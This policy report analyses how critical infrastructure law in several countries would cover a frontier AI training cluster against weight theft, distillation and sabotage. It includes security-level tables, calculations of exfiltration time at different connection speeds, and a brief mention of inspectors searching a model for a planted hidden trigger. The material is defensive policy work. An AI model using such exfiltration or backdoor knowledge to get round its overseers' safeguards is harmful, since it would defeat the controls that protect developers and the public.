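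The government tabled its AI clause a week later. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models and penalise those that refuse. The developer of a model used by an energy company or a data centre could fall within the bill as a critical supplier. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause, and fears that more regulation would delay Britain's access to new models.

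As Smith reads the law, it could cover the tenant of the example cluster because of who buys the tenant's models, even though renting the site would not be enough. That would close part of the gap between operator and tenant. But the powers Smith describes cover inspection and testing, not emergency shutdown.

### Inspection in the European Union

Under NIS2, the national regulator can demand information, inspect a site, scan systems for weaknesses and order a security audit. It can use these powers on the most important companies, which would include the operator of the example cluster, without evidence that they have broken the rules. For less important companies, it generally needs some sign of a violation.

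The regulator can also give binding instructions, set a deadline for fixing a problem and appoint an officer to monitor compliance for a fixed period. It normally has to tell the company its preliminary findings and allow time for a reply, but can skip this if waiting would hinder an urgent response to an incident. The company can challenge a decision in the national courts. NIS2 does not give the regulator power to operate the company's systems, and most of what an intelligence service could do depends on each country's law.

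The EU's AI Act extends to the tenant if it sells a general-purpose model in the EU. The European Commission can demand documents and, if these are not enough, evaluate the model. It can request access through the customer interface or by other technical means, including source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, but the process is much too slow to interrupt a theft.

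The Commission can evaluate a model through the customer interface without taking a copy of the weights from the tenant. For example, it can test whether the model helps people write malicious software by requesting that help. Inspectors may need deeper access to search for a hidden trigger that someone planted during training, but they could do this on the tenant's own machines.

### China's duties to cooperate

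In China, officials identify which companies operate critical information infrastructure and notify them. The operators must vet people in key security posts, assess their systems at least once a year and report major incidents. They must also cooperate with security inspections by their sector's authority, the police, the state security service and the bodies responsible for secrecy and encryption.

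If an operator wants to buy network equipment or services that might affect national security, it has to submit the purchase for a security review. In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that products from the American memory maker Micron had failed such a review and told critical infrastructure operators to stop buying them. This power gives the state a veto over a training cluster's supply chain.

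Much of the state's access does not depend on whether a cluster is designated as critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity Law requires all network operators to give the police and state security agencies technical support in protecting national security and investigating crime. The Data Security Law requires companies to hand over data for the same purposes, and the National Intelligence Law tells organisations to support intelligence work. The agencies need approval under their own procedures, but these laws do not require a warrant from an independent court. A company can in principle sue government bodies, but it would be unlikely to win against the state security service.

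### The United States relies on other statutes

An American sector designation would not give CISA the power to inspect a cluster, because the company can refuse the agency's inspections and scans. The main exception to this voluntary approach is CISA's power under CIRCIA to issue subpoenas over unreported incidents. The government needs another law for any stronger power.

| Statute | Trigger | What it could reach | What it could not reach |
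|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | National defence need | Priority for government orders; records and premises, for inquiries under the act | Direct operation of the cluster |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Declared emergency over a largely foreign threat | Transactions and property with a foreign interest | A purely domestic dispute |
| Communications Act, section 706 | For wired networks, a proclaimed war or threat of war | Communications lines and facilities | Probably the weights on the tenant's servers |

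The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put contracts for national defence ahead of other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. Its definition of national defence includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so designating a cluster as critical infrastructure helps bring it under the Act. The government could move the example cluster to the front of the queue for replacement transformers, or require a security firm to deal with the theft before working for other customers.

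The act also lets the government demand records and inspect premises to administer it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used this power to make developers report on their largest training runs and how they protected the model weights. An inquiry under the act must have a defined scope and purpose, which would make it awkward to use for pursuing a thief. An order to produce information about how the weights are secured also doesn't clearly require a developer to hand them over. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

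The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president investigate, block or prohibit transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The government could freeze the thief's American assets and forbid companies to deal with the foreign firm whose server received the file. It could not use the act to take over an American-owned cluster just because it disliked how the owner ran it. Foreign investment in the company might give the government an argument for a wider order, which the company would certainly contest.

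Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closest to a takeover power. If the president proclaims a war or a threat of war, the government can close facilities for wire communication or take control of them, with compensation for the owner. This would probably cover the carrier whose fibre runs to the example cluster. It is doubtful that it would cover the cluster itself, because its chips perform computation rather than carry communications. A theft by spies also would not ordinarily count as a threat of war.

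The courts have also limited what a president can take without a statute. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. A president who seized a training cluster by citing only its status as critical infrastructure would probably face the same objection.

The government's best tool during a theft may be an ordinary search warrant. In April 2021, with a court's permission, the FBI copied hackers' backdoors as evidence and then deleted them from hundreds of privately owned American mail servers, without asking the owners first. This step-in did not depend on critical infrastructure status. A warrant has to describe what agents may search and take, so it would be a poor basis for running a cluster for weeks.

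### The night of the theft

Suppose the tenant's engineers notice the theft when 400 gigabytes have gone to an unknown server abroad and 600 are left. The rest will take 80 minutes to transfer at one gigabit per second, or more than 13 hours at a tenth of that speed.

In the fast case, a minister is unlikely to receive the warning, take legal advice and sign an order in time. The tenant can stop the transfer by blocking the account or asking the operator to disconnect the network. The state would mainly have to help beforehand, by making sure that someone on the night shift is allowed to do this without first contacting the chief executive. In the slow case, there is time for an order, but a company that knows it is being robbed would rarely need one to act.

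The table assumes that Australia has declared the cluster critical, that Britain's bill is in force, and that China treats the cluster as critical information infrastructure.

| State | What it could order that night | Could officials see or copy the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Cut the connection and preserve evidence; ASD could act if the company would not or could not | Yes, if necessary and proportionate |
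| Britain | Make the operator isolate systems and hand over information | Not by taking over the systems; consent or a warrant might allow it |
| EU | Make the operator fix its security, if the regulator acted urgently | Not normally under NIS2 |
| China | Demand help from both companies | Probably |
| United States | Nothing under the label; a court could issue a warrant | With consent, or if the warrant covered them |

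In Australia, the minister normally notifies the company and gives it a chance to respond before making a declaration, so the minister cannot count on making one after the theft has begun. In Britain and the EU, an order to the operator could stop the transfer, but the operator usually cannot tell which researcher's account is sending the file. In the United States, the tenant would probably invite the FBI in, and the tenant's lawyers would decide how much the agents could see.

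After the transfer stops, the state can also warn other developers and ask a friendly government to seize the receiving server. Logs, account records and a description of the model would be enough for most of this, and investigators can trace the weights without having a copy of them.

### How state access creates another path for leaks

Investigators often copy the entire disk of a compromised server to study it without changing the original. If the disk holds a checkpoint, the copy includes the model's weights. The tenant then has to trust an evidence store it cannot inspect and everyone with access to it. Encryption protects the copy only if the key is kept elsewhere. On a running cluster, an official with full administrator rights could probably access the weights while the chips were using them.

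Permanent monitoring adds a different risk because government software on the example cluster's network would need regular updates and an outside connection. An attacker who took over the update system could enter the cluster through a program that the operator was legally forbidden to remove. If every frontier cluster ran the same software, a flaw in it could expose them all.

Foreign spies have exploited this kind of access before. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. Intelligence agencies can also lose their own secrets. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, and other attackers soon used them in the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks.

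An agency might protect weights better than an AI developer would, and these cases do not show that it would protect them worse. But even a well-guarded second copy is another copy that could be stolen. Officials may also share what they learn. Telecompaper reports that the British government wants to limit international information sharing under its bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which would still allow sharing with 35 foreign countries.

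There are still good reasons to give the state some access. A company may play down a theft to protect its share price, or may not know that its own security chief is working for the thief. A state that suspects tampering may want to run its own tests on the model rather than accept the developer's word. But a state could also use these powers to pressure an AI company in an unrelated dispute, which is another reason to tie them closely to an incident.

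A law can give the state most of the powers it needs without giving it the model weights. A named official should be able to order the company, within minutes and at any time of day or night, to disconnect the cluster, preserve evidence and hand over logs. Inspectors should work on the company's premises and machines, and the company should record what they open. Monitoring software should be able to read traffic records but not checkpoints, and the company should be able to turn it off if the software itself is compromised.

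Copying weights should require a separate authorisation, which a judge should grant only if satisfied that testing the weights on site would not be enough. The authorisation should name the people who may handle the copy and set a date by which they must destroy it. Australia's list of permitted acts puts copying data alongside disconnecting a computer, but copying is harder to reverse because a government cannot recall a leaked copy.

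## Checking whether designation stops the theft of model weights

Designating the example cluster would help protect the model weights stored there only if it got the operator and the tenant to adopt security measures that might stop a thief. A government first has to decide which thieves it wants to keep out, because measures that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service.

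### From amateurs to the most capable states

The usual benchmark comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The study lists 38 attack routes in nine groups, including stolen passwords, bribed employees, tapped cables, tampered equipment and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real targets.

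The researchers divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, called OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). They asked the experts how likely each class was to succeed with each route against an ordinary technology company. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, describes a system that could probably hold off the matching class of attacker, and includes everything in the levels below it.

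| Level | Attackers it should hold off | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multi-factor authentication |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, an insider threat programme |
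| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, weights encrypted even while in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, eight independent layers of security |

Some attacks are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. But eight of the 38 attack routes are realistic only for the two most capable classes of attacker, so a company that has prepared for criminals may never have considered them.

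The earlier example of theft, using a researcher's stolen password, should fail at a fairly low security level. SL1 includes multi-factor authentication, and at SL3 even an authorised researcher works through software designed to make copying the whole weights file difficult. Those measures would be much less reliable if a foreign intelligence service had recruited the engineer who maintains that software.

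RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 attacker. They also disagreed about whether a developer must reduce the number of people who can access the weights to the low tens. RAND did not intend the levels as a compliance regime, so a law that required "SL4" without spelling out the measures would be hard to enforce. Its drafters should also not promise that the measures will always work.

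### How far developers have got

There is little public evidence about the level any developer has reached. *Security*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few were perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This was an informal guess and is now a year and a half old.

Developers tend to describe their security on their own scales. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said it had more than 100 security controls, including early limits on outgoing data. The controls were meant to stop criminals and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company, which is closest to SL3 on RAND's scale. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework did use the RAND levels, but to recommend security for models with particular dangerous abilities rather than to report what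 the company had achieved. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) found that developers' published frameworks also differ in when they call for more security and which controls they would add.

The most detailed plan for SL5 is the March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, up to $1 billion and years to work. They aim for developers to be capable of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Because secure buildings and chips take years to plan, they concentrate on what developers need to start now.

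In their design, the developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. This network contains "weight enclaves", smaller networks that hold the weights and run only approved software. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives under guard. Two people must approve critical operations, and staff with the most access undergo the deepest vetting.

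Some of this is not yet possible with ordinary commercial equipment. Chips normally have to decrypt the weights to compute with them. According to Thiergart and colleagues, protecting the memory that holds the decrypted weights on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends partly on the server's main processor, and commercial designs are not intended to resist physical attacks. The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Some of the strongest network encryption devices are available only to governments and their contractors.

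In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible with the technology of the time and thought some measures might take about five years. But RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could use proven technology to build very secure sites that only run finished models. These sites would have fixed software, few connections and tight limits on who can enter. A training cluster would be much harder to run that way because researchers may change the code every day. Nevo, the lead researcher of the 2024 study, has since called for a national effort to close the remaining gaps (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*).

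Official standards are less ambitious so far. Governments have mostly treated AI data centres as ordinary data centres, with no separate security requirements, as the think tank New America pointed out in 2025. But in June 2026 the European standards body ETSI published requirements for AI computing platforms, including a ban on remote access to the most powerful type of administrator account, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

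The US standards agency NIST followed in July with a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which is voluntary for private companies. The draft covers the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to later work, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The agenda for a July workshop at NIST (2026) included talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a separate government framework for AI data centres. A legislature wanting to require a particular security level could soon have several texts to cite, but most are new or still drafts.

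### Which controls do the laws require?

The table shows whether critical infrastructure regimes demand the six kinds of control that matter most for the example cluster. "Required" means the rules name the control or something close to it. "Implied" means a broader duty, or a regulator's power to demand more, would probably cover it. "Absent" means a company could comply without it.

The comparison overstates what these regimes do, because it treats each regime's duties as binding on whichever company holds the weights. In practice, most of those duties bind only the operator.

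| Control | First appears at | US sector label | UK bill | EU NIS2 | Australian act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few copies of the weights | SL2 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Hardware limits on outgoing data | SL4 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Hardware-protected computing | SL4 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Insider vetting | SL3 | Absent | Implied | Required for some roles | Required for critical workers |
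| Supply-chain checks | SL2 | Absent | Implied | Required | Required |
| Attack tests by outsiders | SL2 | Absent | Implied | Implied | Implied |

Critical infrastructure regimes cover best the security controls that a bank or a power company also needs, but they omit those specific to guarding a single very large and valuable file, such as a model's weights.

Infrastructure law can make model weights easier to steal by requiring extra copies. NIS2 requires backups, which are essential for a hospital that might lose its patient records. However, a developer that keeps four full backups of its weights gives a thief four more places to steal them from. The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting the backups and storing the keys elsewhere, but a regulator used to worrying about lost data might not think to ask for this.

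Britain could add some of the missing controls most easily. Ofcom could explain in its guidance that "appropriate and proportionate" security at a large training cluster includes limits on outgoing data. But Ofcom could impose these limits only on the operator.

### Thirteen minutes or three months

A limit on outgoing data is the easiest of the six controls to quantify. The time to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. The example cluster's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, so a connection that carries 10 billion bits a second can move them in 800 seconds.

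| Speed of the outgoing connection | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Share copied after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | All |
| 31 megabits per second | 3 days | All |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 3 per cent |

Over a fast connection, the thief would probably finish copying the weights before anyone noticed, so a report filed within the 72 hours allowed by CIRCIA's proposed rule would come too late to prevent the theft.

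If transfers were limited to 1 megabit per second, the report would be much more useful. Even if the tenant noticed the transfer on the first day and took the full three days to report it, the thief would have less than 5 per cent of the file. That would leave time to trace the account, and even for a minister to sign an order. An imperfect limit would still help, because slowing a theft from minutes to weeks gives guards and monitoring software many more chances to catch it.

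Model weights are easier to guard than most secrets because nobody can memorise a terabyte of data or read it out over the telephone. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that drew on 21 security experts, calls them "uniquely defensible" for this reason.

The limit has to allow for compression. The example model uses one byte for each weight, but a thief who could run software inside the cluster might compress each weight to half a byte, usually with a modest loss of quality. Copying the model would then take 46 days. A thief could also use several connections at once, so the limit has to apply to all data leaving the cluster, including data sent over the separate networks that technicians use to manage servers.

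The experts in the 2024 study disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Each view may be right for some sites. One megabit per second can carry about 20,000 words of English each second, which is plenty for researchers who mainly need to read results from a training run. A busy public service might have to send out 10 million words a second, which would take 480 megabits per second. At that rate, a thief could remove the terabyte in under five hours.

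Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave. The limit therefore suits clusters used only for training better than clusters that also serve customers. It would also make it much harder to train one model across several sites, because the sites constantly exchange large amounts of data. Some developers would have to abandon that method or change it substantially.

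Slow connections don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so the higher levels also call for searches and supervised access. These measures don't protect copies kept elsewhere. In 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online, which no security measure at Meta's data centres could have prevented.

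### Two intrusions into designated sectors

President Clinton's 1998 directive treated American communications, energy, transport and water systems as critical infrastructure. Chinese state hackers have since broken into networks in all four sectors.

The hacking group Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt services if a conflict broke out over Taiwan. In February 2024 CISA and its partners reported that the hackers had been inside some victims' networks for at least five years. According to the American Security Project, the FBI identified about 200 compromised infrastructure organisations, including 13 gas pipeline operators, the port of Houston and New York's public transport authority. The hackers also spent ten months inside a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts.

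Salt Typhoon was after information, so it is the closer comparison for stolen weights. It was behind the telephone company intrusions that American officials disclosed in 2024, and telephone service continued throughout. By December that year the White House had counted nine American telecommunications companies among the victims. In August 2025 the FBI put the total at about 200 American organisations, with victims in 80 countries.

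According to an earlier US intelligence assessment, several foreign agencies could penetrate American critical infrastructure. RAND concluded from this that the requirements and resources that came with critical infrastructure status were not enough to keep foreign states out reliably.

The cases are strong evidence that designation alone does not keep out a determined foreign state, but weaker evidence about what strict rules could do, because many of the victims were subject to few such rules. The Environmental Protection Agency tried in 2023 to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems, then withdrew the plan after several states sued. The telecommunications regulator ruled in January 2025 that existing law required telephone companies to secure their networks, but reversed itself ten months later. The grid has binding standards, but they apply to the high-voltage system and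 probably required little of a town utility like Littleton's.

There is also no count of the attacks that failed. A developer that can rent the example cluster has far more money for security than a town utility, although it would attract more capable attackers. CISA's relationships with infrastructure companies may also have helped uncover these campaigns. Finding an intruder after five years can still help prevent a future blackout, but an intruder seeking model weights would probably have stolen them years earlier.

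### Do binding standards work better?

The best-known test is the American electricity grid. After a blackout in 1965 cut power to more than 30 million people, the industry set up a body that wrote voluntary reliability rules. According to Mitch and colleagues, some companies did not fully follow the rules, and the body eventually asked for the power to enforce them. Congress granted that power in 2005, two years after an even larger blackout. The standards that followed cover physical security and cybersecurity.

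Sahin, Sahin and colleagues (2025) note that utilities widely regard the NERC CIP standards, the grid's security rules, as essential for a basic level of security. For *Effect of NERC CIP Standards on BES Reliability*, Ladendorff interviewed experts who had implemented the standards, and they said that the grid had become more reliable. But their careers depended on the standards, and reliability is not the same as keeping secrets. *The effect of the NERC CIP standards on the reliability* of the North American grid, an article from Idaho National Laboratory, asked whether any data supported the claim that the grid had become more secure, or whether it was speculation.

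There is better evidence that enforcement makes companies adopt security measures. For years, American defence contractors could simply declare that they met the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules. When auditors checked a sample in 2019, they found contractors that lacked multi-factor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. Many contractors now need an independent assessment before they can win a contract. Mitch and colleagues recount that health regulators also relied mostly on self-assessment at first, and found widespread violations once they began to audit.

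Audits can fail too. Some scanning tools used to certify payment card systems missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The number of American health privacy investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches rose. Federal cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without an update. A regulator of training clusters would face the same problems in a field that changes much faster.

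Europe's first network security directive, the predecessor of NIS2, also had mixed results. Each country decided which companies were essential, and in 2019 the European Commission found that the number per country ranged from 20 to almost 11,000. A year later, the Commission reviewed the directive and concluded that businesses were still not resilient enough and that protection varied too much between countries. This is one reason NIS2 uses common size thresholds and sets out more detailed duties.

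Mitch and colleagues could not say which regimes produce the best security, because there is too little public data on breaches at the companies those regimes cover. Enforced standards seem to get more companies to take basic precautions, and these precautions probably stop ordinary criminals and some insiders. No one has shown that they would stop Salt Typhoon. In the example cluster, enforcement could plausibly bring a careless tenant up to SL2 or SL3, but reaching the higher levels would also take better chips and help from the state.

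Designation itself appears to add little, because the inspections and penalties that change behaviour come from separate laws. The strictest model that Mitch and colleagues propose would apply these measures to AI developers without any designation. A new agency would inspect developers, test their systems by attacking them, and have the power to suspend their operations. The researchers expect this model to provide the most security of their options and to burden industry the most.

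### Contracts, electricity and help from spies

A government can also require better security through the contracts it signs when it buys AI. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, Congress directed the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI it purchases and to include the framework in its contracts. The framework must cover risks from staff and suppliers, tampering, and the theft of AI systems. If the tenant of the example cluster wanted to sell its model to the Pentagon, these terms could require controls that a sector designation would not. They would also bind the company that holds the weights.

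Security terms in defence procurement contracts do not bind a developer that does not want defence customers. If the terms cover only the systems that serve the Pentagon, a developer might guard the weights well on those systems but keep a poorly guarded copy at its commercial site. A thief would go to the commercial site, so the contract has to cover every copy.

Other benefits could appeal to developers with no interest in defence work. IFP proposes "Special Compute Zones", where the government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for clusters of at least 5,000 MW. In return, developers and computing companies would have to invest in security. IFP argues that a company may fall behind if it spends heavily on security and its rivals do not, so the government should offer something valuable enough to compensate. Fast access to electricity might be enough. But as with the federal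 land leases described earlier, a company with its own power supply has little reason to accept the terms.

Only intelligence agencies can test a cluster with the methods that foreign services use, and they know things about job applicants' foreign contacts that no private background check would reveal. Mitch and colleagues recommend giving developers wider access to government attack tests and vetting programmes, neither of which requires a new critical infrastructure sector. For a developer trying to get from SL3 to SL4, this help would probably be more useful than anything CISA normally offers. But it also brings state officials closer to the weights, which creates a risk of leaks.

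### Copying a model without its weights

Even if the weights file were perfectly protected, attackers could still copy what the model can do. A distillation attack, which copies a model by querying it, usually produces a model weaker than the original but costs much less than training one from scratch. RAND's 38 attack routes include distillation and model extraction, in which an attacker tries to work out the weights from the model's responses.

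In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Claude's answers went out through the same channel as those sent to other customers, so neither a guard at the data centre nor an ordinary limit on outgoing data would have made much difference.

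Defences against distillation are mostly commercial, such as checking who customers are, limiting how much each can ask and sharing lists of suspicious accounts with rivals. Guo and Tomlinson expect data centres to help detect distillation, but the operator of the example cluster usually cannot read the tenant's traffic. The developer can much more easily notice hundreds of accounts asking similar questions. A cluster used only for training has no customers, but the model becomes exposed as soon as the tenant offers it to customers.

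Research knowledge is even harder to contain because it can leave in an email or an employee's memory. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned those methods early could save years of work. In 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems that held the models. IAPS notes that the company decided not to notify the authorities because it believed the hacker was acting alone.

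Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing research into compartments so that fewer people know how everything fits together. At the highest levels, this could include restricting researchers' travel and communications, which would slow the work and drive some researchers away. None of the infrastructure regimes compared here requires anything close to that. A government that designates the example cluster to preserve a national lead in AI should therefore expect to protect only part of that lead, even if nobody copies the weights.

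## Checking whether designation stops sabotage and physical attack

Most saboteurs, unlike thieves, want the example cluster to stop. Legislators wrote infrastructure law with stoppages in mind, so designation should be more useful against sabotage than against theft. The exception is an attacker who corrupts the model without stopping the cluster.

| Threat | What infrastructure rules can make the operator do | What they mostly miss |
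|---|---|---|
| Drones and missiles | Install backup power, write recovery plans | Stopping the drone |
| Intruders and insiders | Control access, check some staff | The tenant's own staff |
| Attacks on power, cooling and fibre | Keep backup supplies | Substations and waterworks that others own |
| Tampered equipment | Check suppliers | Faults hidden well enough to pass the checks |
| Corrupted data or code | Very little | Data and software that the tenant controls |

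The table describes the stricter regimes, such as those of the EU and Australia, since the American label alone requires none of this.

### What a stoppage costs

Suppose an AI chip rents for $2 an hour. The example cluster's 200,000 chips then cost $400,000 an hour, or $9.6 million a day, whether or not they are working. The earlier figure of almost $8 million a day was lower because it included only the capital cost, while rent also covers electricity, staff and profit.

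If the tenant saves a checkpoint every hour and the checkpoints survive, a sudden power cut erases at most an hour of training, worth $400,000. The rest of the cost depends almost entirely on how long the repair takes.

| Event | Time stopped | Cost of idle chips | Training lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripped circuit breaker | 2 hours | $0.8 million | Up to $0.4 million |
| Wrecked cooling pumps | 1 week | $67 million | Up to $0.4 million |
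| Destroyed main transformer, no spare | 1 year | $3.5 billion | Up to $0.4 million |
| Fire that destroys every checkpoint 60 days into a run | Depends on the damage | Depends on the damage | $576 million |

Manufacturers build large power transformers to order, and replacing one takes a year or more. A spare costing $10 million would pay for itself if it shortened the stoppage by just over a day.

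The $3.5 billion is close to a worst case. A large site usually has several transformers, so losing one might stop only part of the cluster, and the tenant could resume training from its checkpoint elsewhere if it found enough available chips. Finding them could be difficult because, according to the American Security Project, demand for AI computing exceeds supply, and about 60 per cent of the data centre capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026.

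### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, early in the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some cases water from fire suppression caused further damage. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, as calling this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

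AWS divides each region into availability zones so that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others working. The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the usual recovery plans, which rely on a second zone in the same region.

Two months later the UAE region still could not run customers' applications reliably. AWS had stopped billing for it and expected several more months of repairs, according to heise online's *After drone attack*. On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data stored only in one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was effectively offline too. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.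 AWS was replacing the damaged equipment but gave no date for reopening.

The March drones may not have caused all of Bahrain's outage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said on 21 July that they had targeted AWS there again, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026).

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military. AWS declined to comment on the claim, and it is not publicly known whether the March strikes affected any American military computing (Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026)). *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests Iran also aimed to hurt the reputation of America's Gulf allies, impose economic costs and use up scarce air defence missiles.

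If the tenant of the example cluster had kept all its checkpoints in the zone that AWS could not restore, it would have lost the whole training run. A copy in a distant region would have saved it, but sending that copy over the network conflicts with the best defence against theft, the limit of 1 megabit per second discussed earlier. At that rate, a terabyte takes 93 days to transfer. The tenant would have to send encrypted drives by guarded courier instead. With one delivery a day, a strike that destroyed the site could erase about a day of training, worth $9.6 million, plus any training done while the courier was travelling. That is a reasonable loss to risk in exchange for protection against both theft and physical attack.

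### What changed afterwards

The UAE is revising its plans for a 5,000 MW AI campus in Abu Dhabi, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on six unnamed people. The first phase will probably continue with extra protection, while the rest may be spread across the country. Officials are considering:

- drone and missile interceptors, and electronic jamming
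- underground buildings, with the most sensitive facilities inside mountains
- blast-resistant concrete
- additional backup power and cooling

G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going to plan. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a decision.

Spreading out the sites makes it harder to destroy them all at once. But if one training run uses several sites, their chips have to exchange results over long links that an attacker can cut, and each site may hold model weights that must be guarded.

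Companies have mostly moved their customers' work and asked governments for help. Amazon approached the Emirati and Bahraini governments about stronger defences, and other companies reportedly joined the request, according to Statement's *Middle East*. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus but had still not signed a lease in September. The war may not be the only reason. Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that Iran failed to scare investors away because the region's basic attractions remain. That may be true of investment, but new sites are likely to cost more to build and insure.

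### Did legal status make a difference?

Statement reports that Gulf monarchies did not classify data centres as strategic facilities at the time of the strikes. This is a single, rather thin report, but if it is right, the strikes cannot show how well a designated site would have fared. Designation alone would hardly have deterred Iran, since it also targeted Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was presumably much better defended than a data centre.

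Russia provides a closer test. In late August 2026 President Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take control of critical infrastructure whose operators fail to protect it, including from drones. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the new rules were also affecting data centres, especially those serving government agencies and banks, and that some operators had begun to protect their outdoor equipment.

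About six weeks later, Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, the strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation across the country. The buildings housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which use American-designed Nvidia chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Of the sites attacked this year, these were the most like the example cluster.

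It is unclear whether the decree covered the Yandex sites, and six weeks is too short to rebuild anything. Even so, threatening an operator with a takeover does not give it the means to shoot down a drone. In the United States, companies generally may not shoot down drones or jam their signals. In 2016, Congress told the aviation regulator to let owners of critical infrastructure and some other fixed sites apply for limits on drone flights overhead. Such limits would help police deal with a hobbyist or a spy with a camera but would not stop a military attack.

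### Intruders, insiders and tampered parts

The American Security Project judges that US residents are more likely than foreign states to physically attack a data centre in the country. It says protesters and anti-AI groups have already launched homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment. In a survey it cites, 61 per cent of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to American data centres, up from 40 per cent in 2024.

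Generators, transformers and cooling towers usually stand outside the main building, where a rifle or a small drone can reach them. Infrastructure rules suit this problem well because the operator controls the perimeter and an inspector can see whether the fence is intact.

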